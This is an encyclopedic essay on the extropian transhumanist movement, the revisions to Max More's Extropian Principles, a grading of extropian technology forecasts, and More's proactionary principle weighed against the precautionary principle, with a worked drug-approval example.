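# Extropian optimism, the proactionary principle and effective accelerationism

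## The extropians and their principles of progress

The extropians were a transhumanist movement of the late 1980s to the 2000s. They held that science and technology could keep removing the limits of human life, including ageing and death, and that people should be free to speed this up. The movement was always small, but much of the present argument over AI goes back to its mailing list. *The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces today's talk of AI risk to this one odd group of futurists. *An extropian festival*, published by Mindplex, describes four people from the old circle, Max More, Natasha Vita-More, Anders Sandberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, still debating that risk. Yudkowsky regards advanced AI as a threat to human existence, while other participants stress the danger of not building it. Effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, took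 up much of the extropians' optimism.

### A magazine, an institute and a mailing list

Max More and Tom Bell, then graduate students, launched the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ* names the founders as More and "Tom Morrow", Bell's pen name. More had also changed his name, and his earliest articles appeared under the old one, Max T. O'Connor. Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki index of the magazine, lists 17 issues up to 1996. The most frequent contributors in the index include J. Storrs Hall, a writer on nanotechnology, and Nick Szabo, who worked on digital contracts.

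Extropy Institute's *Extropy n.2* (1993) opened with the roboticist Hans Moravec on "Pigs in cyberspace", followed by the programmer Hal Finney on protecting privacy with electronic cash. It also included an essay by More on changing oneself through technology and a piece on molecular-scale computers. Goertzel's *The Extropian Creed* put the readership at several thousand subscribers before the magazine moved to the web in 1997.

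More and Bell also set up the Extropy Institute, which ran the mailing list and a series of conferences. In their anthology of transhumanist writing, More and Vita-More call the institute the first explicitly transhumanist organisation. The institute's programme for its fifth conference lists a keynote by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, "The Singularity Is Near", and a talk by Szabo on smart contracts. The institute closed in 2006.

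The mailing list outlived the magazine and probably mattered more. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers an archive of 256,000 messages. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok (2023) names Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as prominent members. Tabarrok also names Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, whom he considers the three likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin. Reading the archive, he kept finding that the list had covered much of the modern discussion of AI and existential risk by 1996.

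A reporter for The Observer (1995) found the group crammed into a flat in Culver City, California, and described programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, mostly American, gathered around More, a pony-tailed thirty-year-old from Bristol. The FAQ bases the group's libertarianism on the view that anything improves through variation, which produces new forms, and selection, which weeds them. On this account, conservatives dislike variation (new cultures, new identities, new ideas), while modern liberals dislike selection because they will not let any person or idea fail. Extropians claimed to welcome both. Many of their principles apply this view to minds and bodies as well as to markets.

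### Transhumanism and extropy

Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to exceed human biological limits, including ageing. Bostrom (2005) begins *A history of transhumanist thought* by claiming that the desire for new capacities is as old as the human species. The extropians turned this desire into a programme, which they presented as an extension of humanism. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) credits humanists with preferring reason, progress and human well-being to any outside religious authority. Transhumanists go further by treating human nature itself as something to improve, and they do not think a limit deserves respect because it is "natural". More borrowed the physicist Freeman Dyson's line that humanity looks like "a magnificent beginning but not the final word" to express this view.

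*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) uses "transhuman" for people who have already absorbed extropian values and prepared themselves, and "posthuman" for what they might become once technology lets them rebuild their bodies and brains. Posthumans would have unprecedented abilities, be able to reprogram themselves, and potentially be immortal.

"Extropy" is More's own contribution, a word made as the opposite of entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. In 1996 More defined it as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, and in 1998 as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) narrows the definition to living or organisational systems and adds a drive to improve to the capacity for improvement but, like the 1998 version, does not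 include growth.

Unlike entropy, extropy has no units or formula, so nobody could compute whether a given policy raises it. If a change makes a society more intelligent but less diverse, the 1996 definition gives no way to weigh the gain against the loss. In a 2003 prefatory note, More conceded that the word names no real entity or force and is only a metaphor for whatever contributes to human flourishing. This fit More's view of the principles as a whole. In a list post, *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0*, More (2000) described them as a network of connected ideas, "more like attractors than axioms", with no ultimate value from which the rest would follow.

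### The principles from 1996 to 2003

More revised the Extropian Principles repeatedly and told the mailing list that he was never satisfied with them. Version 2.6, dated January 1996, has five principles, whose initials spell BEST DO IT SO. Version 3.0 increased the number to seven, and More admitted that he missed having the acronym.

| Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) | Version 3.11 (2003) |
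|---|---|---|
| Boundless Expansion: an unlimited lifespan, expansion into the universe | Perpetual Progress: an indefinite lifespan, expansion into the universe | Perpetual Progress: an open-ended lifespan, growth in "healthy directions" |
| Self-Transformation: includes reason and self-experimentation | Self-Transformation: adds emotional refinement and relations with others | Self-Transformation: adds perpetual learning |
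| Dynamic Optimism | Practical Optimism | Practical Optimism, also "proaction" |
| Intelligent Technology | Intelligent Technology: a means, never an end in itself | Intelligent Technology: people must design and manage it well |
| Spontaneous Order: the free market | Open Society: free speech, rule of law, dispersed power | Open Society: as in 1998, and against needless hierarchy |
| (part of Self-Transformation) | Self-Direction | Self-Direction |
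| (part of Self-Transformation) | Rational Thinking | Rational Thinking |

Perpetual Progress is the principle that improvement has no natural end point and that people should overcome the limits on it. More explained in 2000 that the old name, Boundless Expansion, had sounded to many readers like growth for growth's sake and made them picture paving over the universe. The new name emphasized improvement. A list member had complained that the new principle was the opposite of the old one and that the change was political correctness. More found the suggestion "quite annoying" and pointed to the text, where most of the content is the same. In both the 1996 and 1998 versions, extropians want to remove political, cultural, biological and psychological limits, to expand into space and to advance "without end".

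The surrounding prose did change, though. In 1996 More attacked an "apocalyptic environmentalism" that imagines catastrophes and uses them to try to strangle human evolution. He left that passage out of the 1998 version, where he called for a rational, non-coercive environmentalism and wanted extropians to avoid both complacency and recklessness. He also wrote in 1998 that longer lives "may" make people wiser and more far-sighted, where in 1996 he had written "will." By 2003 he had removed any mention of expanding into the universe from the brief statement of the principle.

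Self-Transformation applies the same demand to the individual, calling for moral, intellectual and physical self-improvement through critical thinking and experiment, and eventually through altering the body and brain. In the 1996 version, More openly discusses biostasis, the preservation of the body at low temperature in the hope of later revival, and "uploading", the transfer of a personality from a biological body to a better one. Neither appears under this principle in the 1998 version, where More instead added a paragraph about other people. He argues that because everybody lives among others, self-transformation includes becoming more honest and benevolent, and that anyone who wants to improve other people may do so only by example and persuasion.

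Practical Optimism, the principle that positive expectations should drive action, in place of faith or passive hope, was previously called "Dynamic Optimism". Dan Fabulich, a list member, objected that the earlier name was easy to explain but should not need explaining. In reply, More (1998) proposed "Practical" in *Re: Extropian Principles 3.0*, and in 2000 More said the point was doing rather than hoping and wishing.

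The small edits between versions are more informative than the title. In 1996 More wrote that reaching one's goals "requires only" self-belief, hard work and a willingness to revise one's strategy. In 1998 he cut the word "only" and a sentence about the Singularity, a point some extropians expected accelerating technology to bring, after which change would be too fast for anyone to foresee what life would be like. He added that practical optimism "means critical optimism" and that it is also a kind of realism, because it takes the world as it is. In the 2003 version, practical optimists commit themselves to discovering some potent cures for old human ailments, whereas the earlier versions said only that extropians foresaw such cures. More also replaced the battle cry of the two earlier versions, "Forward! Upward! Outward!", with a suggestion to try again with a fresh approach. He used "proaction"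 as a synonym for rational, active optimism, a year before he named the proactionary principle, an alternative to precaution in technology policy.

The principle of Intelligent Technology changed least. All three versions call for science and technology to lift limits that come from biology, culture and environment, and welcome the prospect of people merging with their machines. The principle included caution from the start, so this cannot be a later concession to critics. More wrote in 1996 that extropians favour "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", while refusing to stifle progress or cringe before the unfamiliar. The 1998 revision adds that extropians do not pursue technological advance for its own sake. More wants tools to suit people, rather than people having to adapt to their tools. The 1996 and 1998 versions list artificial intelligence among a dozen or so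 technologies that would speed up the transformation, and give it no special place as either a hope or a threat.

More revised the fifth principle, spontaneous order, the most. A spontaneous order arises from many separate decisions without anybody planning it. The standard example, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is a market, where prices carry information that no single planner could collect. In 1996 More wrote that the free market embodies the principle, though no pure free market exists yet, and that humanity is evolving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of distributed power among autonomous agents.

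The 1998 version keeps the hostility to central control by self-appointed experts almost word for word, but drops the claim to know which economic system should replace it. The word "market" does not occur in any of the seven principles. More asks for freedom of speech and experiment, the rule of law and the decentralisation of power, and says that extropians can pursue their goals in many types of open society, though not in theocracies or under authoritarian or totalitarian rule.

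*Extropian Principles 3.0* (More, 1998), the post that announced the change, mentions the replacement in half a sentence and gives no reason for it. About six weeks earlier, Fabulich had argued that markets are one technology among others, so a person who expects some moneyless system to allocate resources better could still be an extropian. More replied that a moneyless system might well be a market in his broad sense of the word, and that he wanted to keep an explicit preference for markets. But he added that he would revise the principles if centralised allocation one day proved superior. He had even drafted a paragraph explaining that support for markets was not a defence of existing corporations and banks. The final text includes neither that paragraph nor the explicit preference for markets. Judging from the sequence of drafts, More seems to have accepted Fabulich's point in the end,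 or at least decided that a broader principle would serve the same purpose with fewer quarrels.

The same exchange explains the name of Self-Direction. The draft had called it "Self-Ownership", but More came to agree with Fabulich that ownership is mainly a political idea. He had wanted the psychological sense in which people "own" their emotions. Most of the content was already in the 1996 principles, under Self-Transformation: people must be free to judge the risks of experiments on themselves and must take responsibility for the outcome, and coercion is unacceptable even for their own protection or for the common good. In 1998 More kept the rejection of coercion but no longer directly named the State as the source of coercion.

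Rational Thinking also began as part of Self-Transformation. As a separate principle, it commits extropians to treating every belief as fallible, accepting no person, institution or book as a final authority, and giving little weight to claims that nobody can check. More had presented the philosophy behind it, pancritical rationalism, at the institute's first conference, in 1994. This doctrine, which comes from the philosopher William Bartley, holds that a rational person keeps all positions open to criticism, including this doctrine itself. Making Rational Thinking a separate principle mattered because the extropians' optimism needed a check.

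### The case for the optimism, and the trouble with choosing it

The extropians argue partly by induction from past progress. More describes the history of life as a series of barriers overcome. Mindless matter produced molecules that copy themselves, nervous systems came to support sensation and then learning, and progress sped up sharply with human thought. He also points to rising living standards and to the number of people working on ageing, computing and biotechnology, which was greater than in all earlier history. On the supposed limits to resources, his reading lists include Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource*, which argues that scarcity raises prices and high prices lead people to look for substitutes, so a resource that seems about to run out seldom stops growth. At most points in the last two centuries, a prediction of a permanent ceiling would have been wrong.

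The argument is respectable, but its conclusion needs careful wording. The fall of many past limits does not show that any particular limit will fall, let alone when. History strongly supports the modest claim that no limit is beyond question, but More conflates it with the grand claim that the unknown "will yield to the ingenious mind".

The central idea of Practical Optimism is that expectations affect effort. People who are certain that ageing cannot be treated do not look for a treatment. This makes mistaken pessimism hard to correct, because the pessimist never runs the trial that would prove him wrong, whereas a mistaken optimist finds out by trying and failing. If the two errors were otherwise equally harmful, that would be a good reason to lean towards hope. It is also why More criticises faith so harshly, since confidence that God, the State or visiting extraterrestrials will solve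 our problems produces the same idleness as despair.

The third part of the case is criticism. Optimism leads to many attempts, including many bad ones, and an open society with free speech and competing institutions sorts the good from the bad. More calls this "social parallel processing" and prefers it to any single plan because changes to complex systems have unintended consequences. He describes the resulting attitude as "radical in intent but cautious in approach". The three parts of the case support one another here, since optimism is safe if criticism catches its errors, and criticism needs the attempts that optimism produces. The whole case assumes that someone survives each failure and can learn from it.

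The main objection is that an attitude adopted for its good effects also influences what a person believes. In the 1998 exchange, More described optimism as "a psychological approach", favoured because it works, much as reason is favoured as a means to knowledge. But reason is useful because it tracks the truth, while optimism could be useful even if the hopeful belief is false. Someone who has resolved to dismiss gloom will eventually have to decide whether a piece of bad news is gloom or evidence. The texts make it easy to slip from attitude to belief, because within a page they describe practical optimism as a readiness to act, a habit of attending to opportunities, and a prediction that progress will continue.

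More replies that the optimism has to be rational and that he built in safeguards. In the brief statement of the principle, he rejects both blind faith and stagnant pessimism, and extropians must admit errors readily. Under Rational Thinking, he adds that they should be wary of the human tendency to settle for any comfortable explanation. This answers the charge that the doctrine endorses wishful thinking. It answers the charge of bias less well, because people who sincerely intend to be rational can still be biased. The optimism principle is also lopsided, since More recommends "constructive skepticism" towards *limiting* beliefs but doesn't ask for matching scrutiny of hopeful ones until four principles later, and then only as part of scrutinizing beliefs in general.

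Whether the safeguards were enough can be partly tested against extropians' forecasts. The forecasts should have been too early about as often as too late if the safeguards worked, and mostly too early if expectation influenced belief.

### What the forecasters got right and wrong

In 1995 seven extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when a series of technologies would arrive. These ranged from indefinite biological lifespans to asteroid eaters, machines that would copy themselves using material from asteroids. Tabarrok graded their predictions 28 years later in the essay *Grading Extropian Predictions*. Forecasts like these are unusually easy to check because each names a technology and a date.

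Drexler came last of the seven. By 2026, he expected complete molecular assemblers (machines that build objects atom by atom), doctors able to revive people from cryonic suspension, uploaded minds, and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. With 2026 nearly over, none of the four has happened, and the last is not remotely in prospect. Nobody has achieved an indefinite lifespan either. Drexler had set too early a date before. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* (2022) revisits the prediction in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that assemblers were about 30 years off, which would have meant 2016.

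Seven people are a small sample, and one drawn from a magazine for enthusiasts is biased towards enthusiasm. But the list archive has similar cases, including one with the calculation written out. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, dated the Singularity to about 2025 in six numbered lines. Computers then managed 10¹² operations a second and the brain was thought to need 10¹⁷, which is 100,000 times more, or between 16 and 17 doublings. At eighteen months per doubling, computers would close the gap in 25 years, by late 2021. They would then do the research themselves, and each doubling in their speed would halve the time needed for the next. The first of these doublings would take eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, for a total of three years, at the end of which computing power "goes to infinity".

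The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on the premises, above all the assumption that speed of thought is the only limit on how quickly chips improve. This ignores the time needed to build factories, obtain materials and run experiments, which faster thinking can't eliminate. Computing power did not become infinite in 2025. AI systems did begin to do serious research around then, so the forecast was much less wrong about when machines would start to rival researchers than about what would follow within three years.

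Others on the list saw the weakness of such reasoning. *PREDICTION*, posted a month after Yudkowsky's message, criticized an old projection that engineers would match the number of circuits in the brain by 1970. It called the figure for the brain "pure guesswork" and noted that human-level AI had not arrived in 1970 or since. In *Re: Paths to Uploading*, Finney (1999) argued more generally that nuclear fusion, AI and space colonies had all been twenty years away since the 1950s, while people had not anticipated the internet, the technology that did transform the world. He thought nanotechnology would keep running into problems and stay twenty years off.

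Finney was right about nanotechnology. His message also records the consensus date for it in the FX game, an online market in which players traded on future events with play money. That date was then the early 2020s. The extropians trusted markets to correct individual error, but this one was too early as well. Finney, though a careful sceptic, was wrong about AI, the biggest technology of the 2020s, which he also expected to "stay at the horizon". The internet, the biggest technology of the 1990s, had not taken everybody by surprise. Drexler, the most over-optimistic forecaster of the seven, had predicted in his 1986 book that there would be a worldwide hypertext system within about a decade, which was very nearly when the web appeared.

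Other long-range forecasters have also often been wrong. Open Philanthropy's review of long-range forecasting discusses 100 technologies that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed in 1967 as likely by the year 2000. A later assessment judged about 45 per cent of these forecasts accurate. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu scored several famous futurists and gave Kurzweil 7 per cent, blaming, among other things, his assumption that exponential trends must continue and his tendency to overstate facts in his own favour. These percentages are not directly comparable, because the forecasts differ in difficulty and the graders in strictness. Experts did no better at predicting AI. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of its arrival and found that the experts contradicted one another.

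The extropian forecasts follow a common pattern. According to *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on wide reading of old predictions but does not claim to be a systematic survey, respectable opinion in any period badly underestimates what will become feasible. Futurists judge feasibility much better, but their dates are often too early, and they foresee social consequences little better than anyone else. This pattern reflects better on the extropians than a simple count of their failed predictions would. It fits the inductive part of their case, which was about limits being overcome and not about when. It also fits the objection, because a hopeful person would tend to predict dates that are too early.

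Grading the forecasts can't settle everything, because in 2026 a technology that will arrive in 2050 can't be distinguished from one that will never arrive. A forecaster who said thirty years when the truth was sixty still understood something. In *My Critique Of Drexler*, written 27 years after *Engines of Creation*, Hanson guessed that the world had come between 10 and 30 per cent of the way to full nanotechnology, with no sign of acceleration, and that one to three centuries remained. On that estimate, Drexler could be right about what physics allows and still be wrong about the date by a factor of several. The extropian principles contain no dates, so a failed forecast doesn't refute them. But many extropians signed up for cryonic suspension or followed ageing research because they hoped to be alive for the results, and decisions like that depend mostly on the date.

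## The proactionary principle and its case against precaution

Anyone who hopes to be alive when treatments for ageing arrive has a stake in how quickly regulators approve new technologies. By the early 2000s, the extropians saw the precautionary principle as a major obstacle. It holds that a threat of harm justifies protective measures before scientists have established cause and effect. In 2004, More proposed replacing it with the proactionary principle, which presumes freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to weigh what people would lose from the restriction. The two principles differ most over the burden of proof, meaning who must show what before a technology can go ahead or a regulator can restrict it.

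### Two wordings of precaution

The precautionary idea goes back at least to German environmental law of the 1970s. Its supporters point to cases such as asbestos, where proof of harm often came too late to prevent severe damage. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite scientific uncertainty "as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation".

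A tougher version followed in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and others met at the Wingspread centre in Racine, Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) calls for precautionary measures when an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, "rather than the public".

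More noted that versions of the precautionary principle differ in how serious the harm must be, whether measures must be cost-effective, and how much evidence is needed. The Rio wording covers only serious or irreversible damage and requires cost-effective measures, while the Wingspread wording covers any harm and has no such requirement. On evidence, More contrasted a drastic version, in which "any possibility" of harm justifies restriction, with a milder one, in which cause and effect need not be fully established. The Wingspread statement takes the milder position on evidence, but More misquoted it. He left out the word "fully", which makes it look as if its signatories would act on no evidence at all.

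*Five charges against the precautionary principle* (Sandin, Peterson and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of precautionary principle. The Rio wording only rules out the argument that uncertainty is a reason to wait, while the Wingspread wording prescribes action. The paper reduces versions of the second kind to one sentence: if there is a threat, which is uncertain, then some kind of action is mandatory. Applying it still requires specifying the threat, the evidence, the action and how binding the duty is, so an objection to one version may not apply to another.

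### The Vital Progress Summit

More's alternative grew out of a dispute about biotechnology. In October 2003 President George W. Bush's bioethics council published *Beyond Therapy*, a report on using medical technology to enhance healthy people. The Extropy Institute (2004) called the report ultraconservative and organised a reply, the Vital Progress Summit, which ran online from 15 to 29 February 2004. Keynote participants wrote statements, invited "catalyst" participants debated them, and anyone else could comment. The institute planned to combine these contributions into a single viewpoint, according to its *Artists for Smart Biotechnology! Press Release*.

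The participants did not deny that technology is dangerous. Kurzweil (2004), in *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, called it a double-edged sword that empowers people's destructive side as well as their creative one. They objected that precaution had become a rule against progress, and that governments had already written it into treaties and regulations. More drew on the discussions to write version 1.0 of the proactionary principle and issued it as a draft for public comment. In *The Proactionary Principle* he credits ten keynote participants, including Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, a researcher on ageing.

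### Six charges and their answers

More's first objection is that precaution always assumes the worst case. He argues that its adherents imagine a release of chemicals setting off a chain of events that ends in disaster, but take for granted that holding back will have no disastrous consequences. Sandin and colleagues had already answered a similar complaint, using the example of an invented food colouring that it would be absurd to ban because its lifetime cancer risk is one in 10¹⁹. They reply that precaution requires some evidence of a hazard, and that regulators can ignore any risk below a set threshold. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) likewise limits the principle to cases where officials have identified a potentially dangerous effect and scientists have evaluated it but could not determine the risk with enough certainty.

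Some defenders do reason from the worst case, though, using the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Given one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. For most purposes that is far too timid. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore confines maximin to cases where nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, people care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options could have unacceptable outcomes, and the threats are realistic. More's charge holds against maximin used without those limits.

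The next two charges are that precaution distracts people from established dangers, such as infection and hunger, and that its adherents assume restrictions do no harm. Restrictions may hold down living standards, on which health depends, and a ban on one hazard may expose people to a worse one. In an example from Sandin and colleagues, a poor country that gives up pesticides risks crop failure and famine. Ahteensuu (2007), in *Defending the precautionary principle against three criticisms*, repeats a real case from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In 2002 Zambia refused thousands of tons of donated American maize because some of it was probably genetically modified. A World Health Organization scenario projected 35,000 or more deaths if Zambia could find no other maize.

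Both papers reply that the fault lies in framing the problem too narrowly, which would distort a cost-benefit analysis just as badly. They propose applying precaution to precautionary measures too, so that a ban has to pass the same test as the thing it bans. Sandin and colleagues admit that using the principle as a slogan may lead officials to focus on one conspicuous threat. The reply successfully defends the principle, but More's complaint about how people use it is still fair.

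The fourth charge is that precaution ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity. More cites the biochemist Bruce Ames's finding that almost all the dangerous chemicals people are exposed to are natural, and complains that activists worry mainly about synthetic ones. The charge is wrong about the Rio Declaration, whose first principle puts human beings at the centre of concern and whose ninth calls for the spread of new technologies. More (2006) later conceded that the precautionary principle does not explicitly favour nature, but argued that people apply it as if it did, using it against human inventions and never against viruses, floods or hurricanes. The Wingspread wording partly supports him, because it allows only an "activity" to trigger precaution.

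Defenders of precaution can build lost benefits into their rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate will save it, others that it will recover anyway, and others that it will die either way. Suppose the death of the lake scores −12 and the compound's harm to animals that drink there scores −5. Under maximin, which selects the option with the least bad worst result, the lake should be left alone, because the worst result is then −12, against −17 with treatment. Another rule minimises regret, the gap between the result and the best result available in the same circumstances. The largest possible regret is 5 from treating the lake and 7 from leaving it, so this rule favours treatment. Some defenders of precaution prefer the regret rule because it gives weight to lost benefits.

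Much of the dispute is about the fifth charge, that precaution illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. More argues that the name "precautionary principle" casts innovators as reckless, so that they must prove safety to people who already distrust them, while activists take no responsibility for the results of overcautious policy. The Wingspread participants thought the existing burden was unfair. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), the organisers' announcement, explains that new products got the benefit of the doubt, and people harmed by them had the difficult task of proving the cause. Another argument for shifting the burden is that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to investigate it, whereas a company whose product is presumed safe may prefer not to know.

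Ahteensuu concedes that a total reversal of the burden of proof cannot work, because nobody can prove that an activity has no harmful effects. European practice does not go nearly that far. According to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary, consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Officials may reverse the burden for other products, but only case by case. More puts the burden on whoever proposes a restriction. Deciding who should lose when the evidence is thin is a value judgement, whichever side makes it.

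Finally, More contrasts precaution with the common law, which makes people liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to the foreseeable risk. He likens precaution to an injunction that no court has issued, and says it dismisses liability. This is hard to reconcile with the Rio Declaration, which asks states to develop laws on liability and compensation, or with SEHN's position that those responsible for an activity should vouch beforehand that it is harmless and also answer for any damage. European courts had also reviewed precautionary measures by 2000. Liability has weaknesses too, because victims often cannot prove what made them ill, and compensation is little use if the damage is irreversible.

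Most of these answers replace strong versions of precaution with moderate ones, which already contain much of what More wanted. Four years before his first draft, the European Commission told officials to keep measures proportionate, weigh the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, involve interested parties and review decisions as the science develops. The Wingspread statement, in lines that More did not quote, calls for an open process that includes affected parties and examines every alternative, "including no action". More's list has nearly the same words. His claim that *all* versions of the precautionary principle are inadequate therefore looks too strong.

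Sunstein objects, however, that the weak versions these defenders favor are trivial, since everybody already accepts that lack of absolute proof is no reason for inaction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that people have often used uncertainty as such a reason. If so, even the weak versions would have changed some decisions.

### The ten components as a decision procedure

More published version 1.2 of *The Proactionary Principle* on 29 July 2005. He compares the principle to a set of Russian dolls and says it has nine component principles, but lists ten. They are easier to follow in the order a decision-maker would need them than in More's order.

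Under the proactionary principle, decisions start from the *freedom to innovate*. Because this freedom is valuable, anyone who proposes restricting a technology bears the burden of proof, and others should scrutinise the proposal closely. If nobody makes the case for a restriction, the technology goes ahead.

Four components govern the assessment. *Objectivity* requires assessors to follow an explicit, structured process based on the available science. They disclose how they made their forecasts, choose disinterested experts, have someone play devil's advocate and submit to review panels. *Comprehensiveness* means comparing all reasonable options, including doing nothing. Assessors count the opportunities lost if society abandons the technology, the risks of whatever would replace it, and diffuse or delayed effects. *Openness* gives everyone the decision may affect a chance to contribute,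 and *simplicity* keeps the methods no more complex than necessary. A more comprehensive assessment is harder to keep simple, and More does not explain how to balance the two.

Assessors then weigh their findings. *Symmetrical treatment* requires them to judge technological and natural risks by the same standard, so that a death from an untreated disease counts as much as a death from the treatment. *Triage* requires them to give known and proven threats to health and the environment priority over hypothetical ones.

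The proactionary principle requires *proportionality* in any restriction. Regulators should consider restricting an activity only if its potential harm is both severe and significantly probable. If the activity also has benefits, they should discount the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. The extent of any restriction must match the extent of the probable effects.

*Prioritisation* guides the choice among measures. Regulators should put humans and other intelligent life before other species, non-lethal threats to human health before threats only to the environment (within reasonable limits), and immediate threats before distant ones. They should also seek the highest expected value by favouring more certain threats over less certain ones and irreversible effects over temporary ones. The remaining component, *renew and refresh*, requires decision-makers to revisit the matter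 once conditions may have changed.

Version 1.0 had only seven factors. In November 2005 More posted another draft to the extropians' mailing list, again with ten components, though not quite the same ones.

| Version 1.0 (2004) | Version 1.2 (July 2005) | Draft of November 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate, burden of proof on restrictors | Freedom to innovate: unchanged | Guard the Freedom to Innovate |
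| Available science, allowing for biases | Objectivity: adds disclosure, devil's advocate, review panels | Use Objective Methods |
| Lost opportunities and substitutes | Comprehensiveness: adds all alternatives, including no action | Be Comprehensive: adds systems thinking |
| (none) | Openness | Be Open |
| (none) | Simplicity | Simplify |
| Known threats before hypothetical ones | Triage | Merged into Prioritize and Triage |
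| Natural and technological risks alike | Symmetrical treatment | Treat Symmetrically |
| Proportionate restrictions | Proportionality | Apply Measures Proportionally |
| Priorities among restrictions | Prioritisation: among all measures against side effects | Prioritize and Triage |
| (none) | Renew and refresh | Renew (Revisit) and Refresh |
| (none) | (none) | Respect Tradeoffs |

In the November draft, "systems thinking" means considering how a technology interacts with other factors, as well as its separate effects. Respect Tradeoffs is the only entirely new item. In *The Proactionary Principle*, More (2005) asks decision-makers to recognise that people hold different values and, where feasible, to let them make their own trade-offs. He later gave the example of poorer countries, which may reasonably accept some environmental damage in return for economic development, as richer countries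 did decades earlier.

### What innovators owe

The most important revision is in the preamble. In version 1.0, More introduced his rules as imperatives that apply "when restrictive measures are proposed", so only people who wanted to restrict something had to follow them. From version 1.2 on, they are responsibilities for anyone considering whether and how to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. An innovator following these rules would have to assess side effects by an open and disciplined method, listen to the people affected, and count harms that fall on others years later. More also expects compensation and repair when things go wrong. He wrote in 2006 that even when a technology should go ahead, there are better and worse ways to test it and plan for contingencies.

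More (2006) is much vaguer about who would hold innovators to this. He prefers industry standards, self-regulation, public scorecards and investor pressure to legal restriction. He adds that regulation does least good against the uses of nanotechnology people fear most, since terrorists won't submit weapons to a government agency for approval. But if an ordinary company skips the assessment, nothing in the ten components stops the launch, because the burden of proof rests on whoever objects. More described the principle as biased against neither innovation nor caution. That fairly describes symmetrical treatment, but not the first component, which favors innovation when the evidence is inconclusive.

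### A worked example

Suppose a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 2 per cent chance of a hidden defect that would cause 50,000 deaths. A two-year trial would detect the defect. The trial would avoid 0.02 × 50,000 = 1,000 expected deaths, but 2 × 10,000 = 20,000 people whom the drug would have saved would die during it. A regulator who insisted on the trial would fall far short of meeting the burden of proof. The trial would break even only if the chance of a defect were 40 per cent, or if the trial took about five weeks.

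The company still may not launch the drug without considering other options, because the principle of comprehensiveness brings them in. A safeguard is worthwhile if it is expected to save more lives than it loses, and staged release can meet that test. Suppose half the patients get the drug at once and the other half six weeks later, and that monitoring the first group would reveal a defect early enough to prevent 80 per cent of the deaths it would cause. The delay would then lead to about 580 deaths, while monitoring would prevent an expected 800, so staged release would save about 220 more lives than an immediate launch. The full trial would save 19,000 fewer than an immediate launch. The advantage of staged release depends on the defect appearing quickly. If it took two years to appear, six weeks of monitoring would miss it, and the delay would lose lives without saving any.

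A strict follower of maximin would choose the trial over an immediate launch, because the worst result is 20,000 deaths with the trial and 50,000 with the launch. If staged release is also an option, maximin favours it, since its worst result is about 10,600 deaths, made up of 10,000 that monitoring fails to prevent and about 580 from the delay. The case does not meet Gardiner's conditions for using maximin anyway, because there is an estimate of the probability and people care very much about the lives to be gained. A moderate precautionary regulator would count the deaths from delay and could well choose the same staged release.

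The two sides would still disagree about who should produce the 2 per cent figure in a real case. For medicines and some other products, European law makes the producer do this work before sale. Under More's default the regulator would have to do it, usually knowing less about the drug than the company does. Invented figures can show how the rule works, but only the historical record could show whether real trials do more harm than they prevent.

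### Known before hypothetical, immediate before distant

More's admirers most like the clauses that rank threats. Econlib (2007) singled out triage, symmetrical treatment and prioritisation for taking account of opportunity cost, the idea that the progress a restriction prevents is as real a loss as the visible damage from a new technology. A reader commented there that the rankings need the qualifier "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal) and could be dangerously misleading without it.

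The reader was right, and the correction matters more than it first appears. A threat that will certainly kill 100 people has an expected loss of 100 lives, while a 1 per cent chance of killing a million has an expected loss of 10,000. The second threat therefore ranks first by expected value but last by certainty. Max More asks for both rankings in a single clause, as if favouring certain threats were the way to find the highest expected value. Expected value already accounts for probability, so ranking by certainty as well counts probability twice.

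Triage has a similar effect. The dangers of a new technology are hypothetical until somebody has used it, so known threats will nearly always take priority. Proportionality also requires that the harm have a "significant probability", but More gives no figure. If 2 per cent falls short, the regulator in the drug example could not consider any restriction, even the cheap one, however many people the defect might kill. If a harm is both distant and irreversible, one clause lowers its priority and another raises it. More does not say which prevails, so it is quite unclear how the principle would handle a failure from which nobody could recover.

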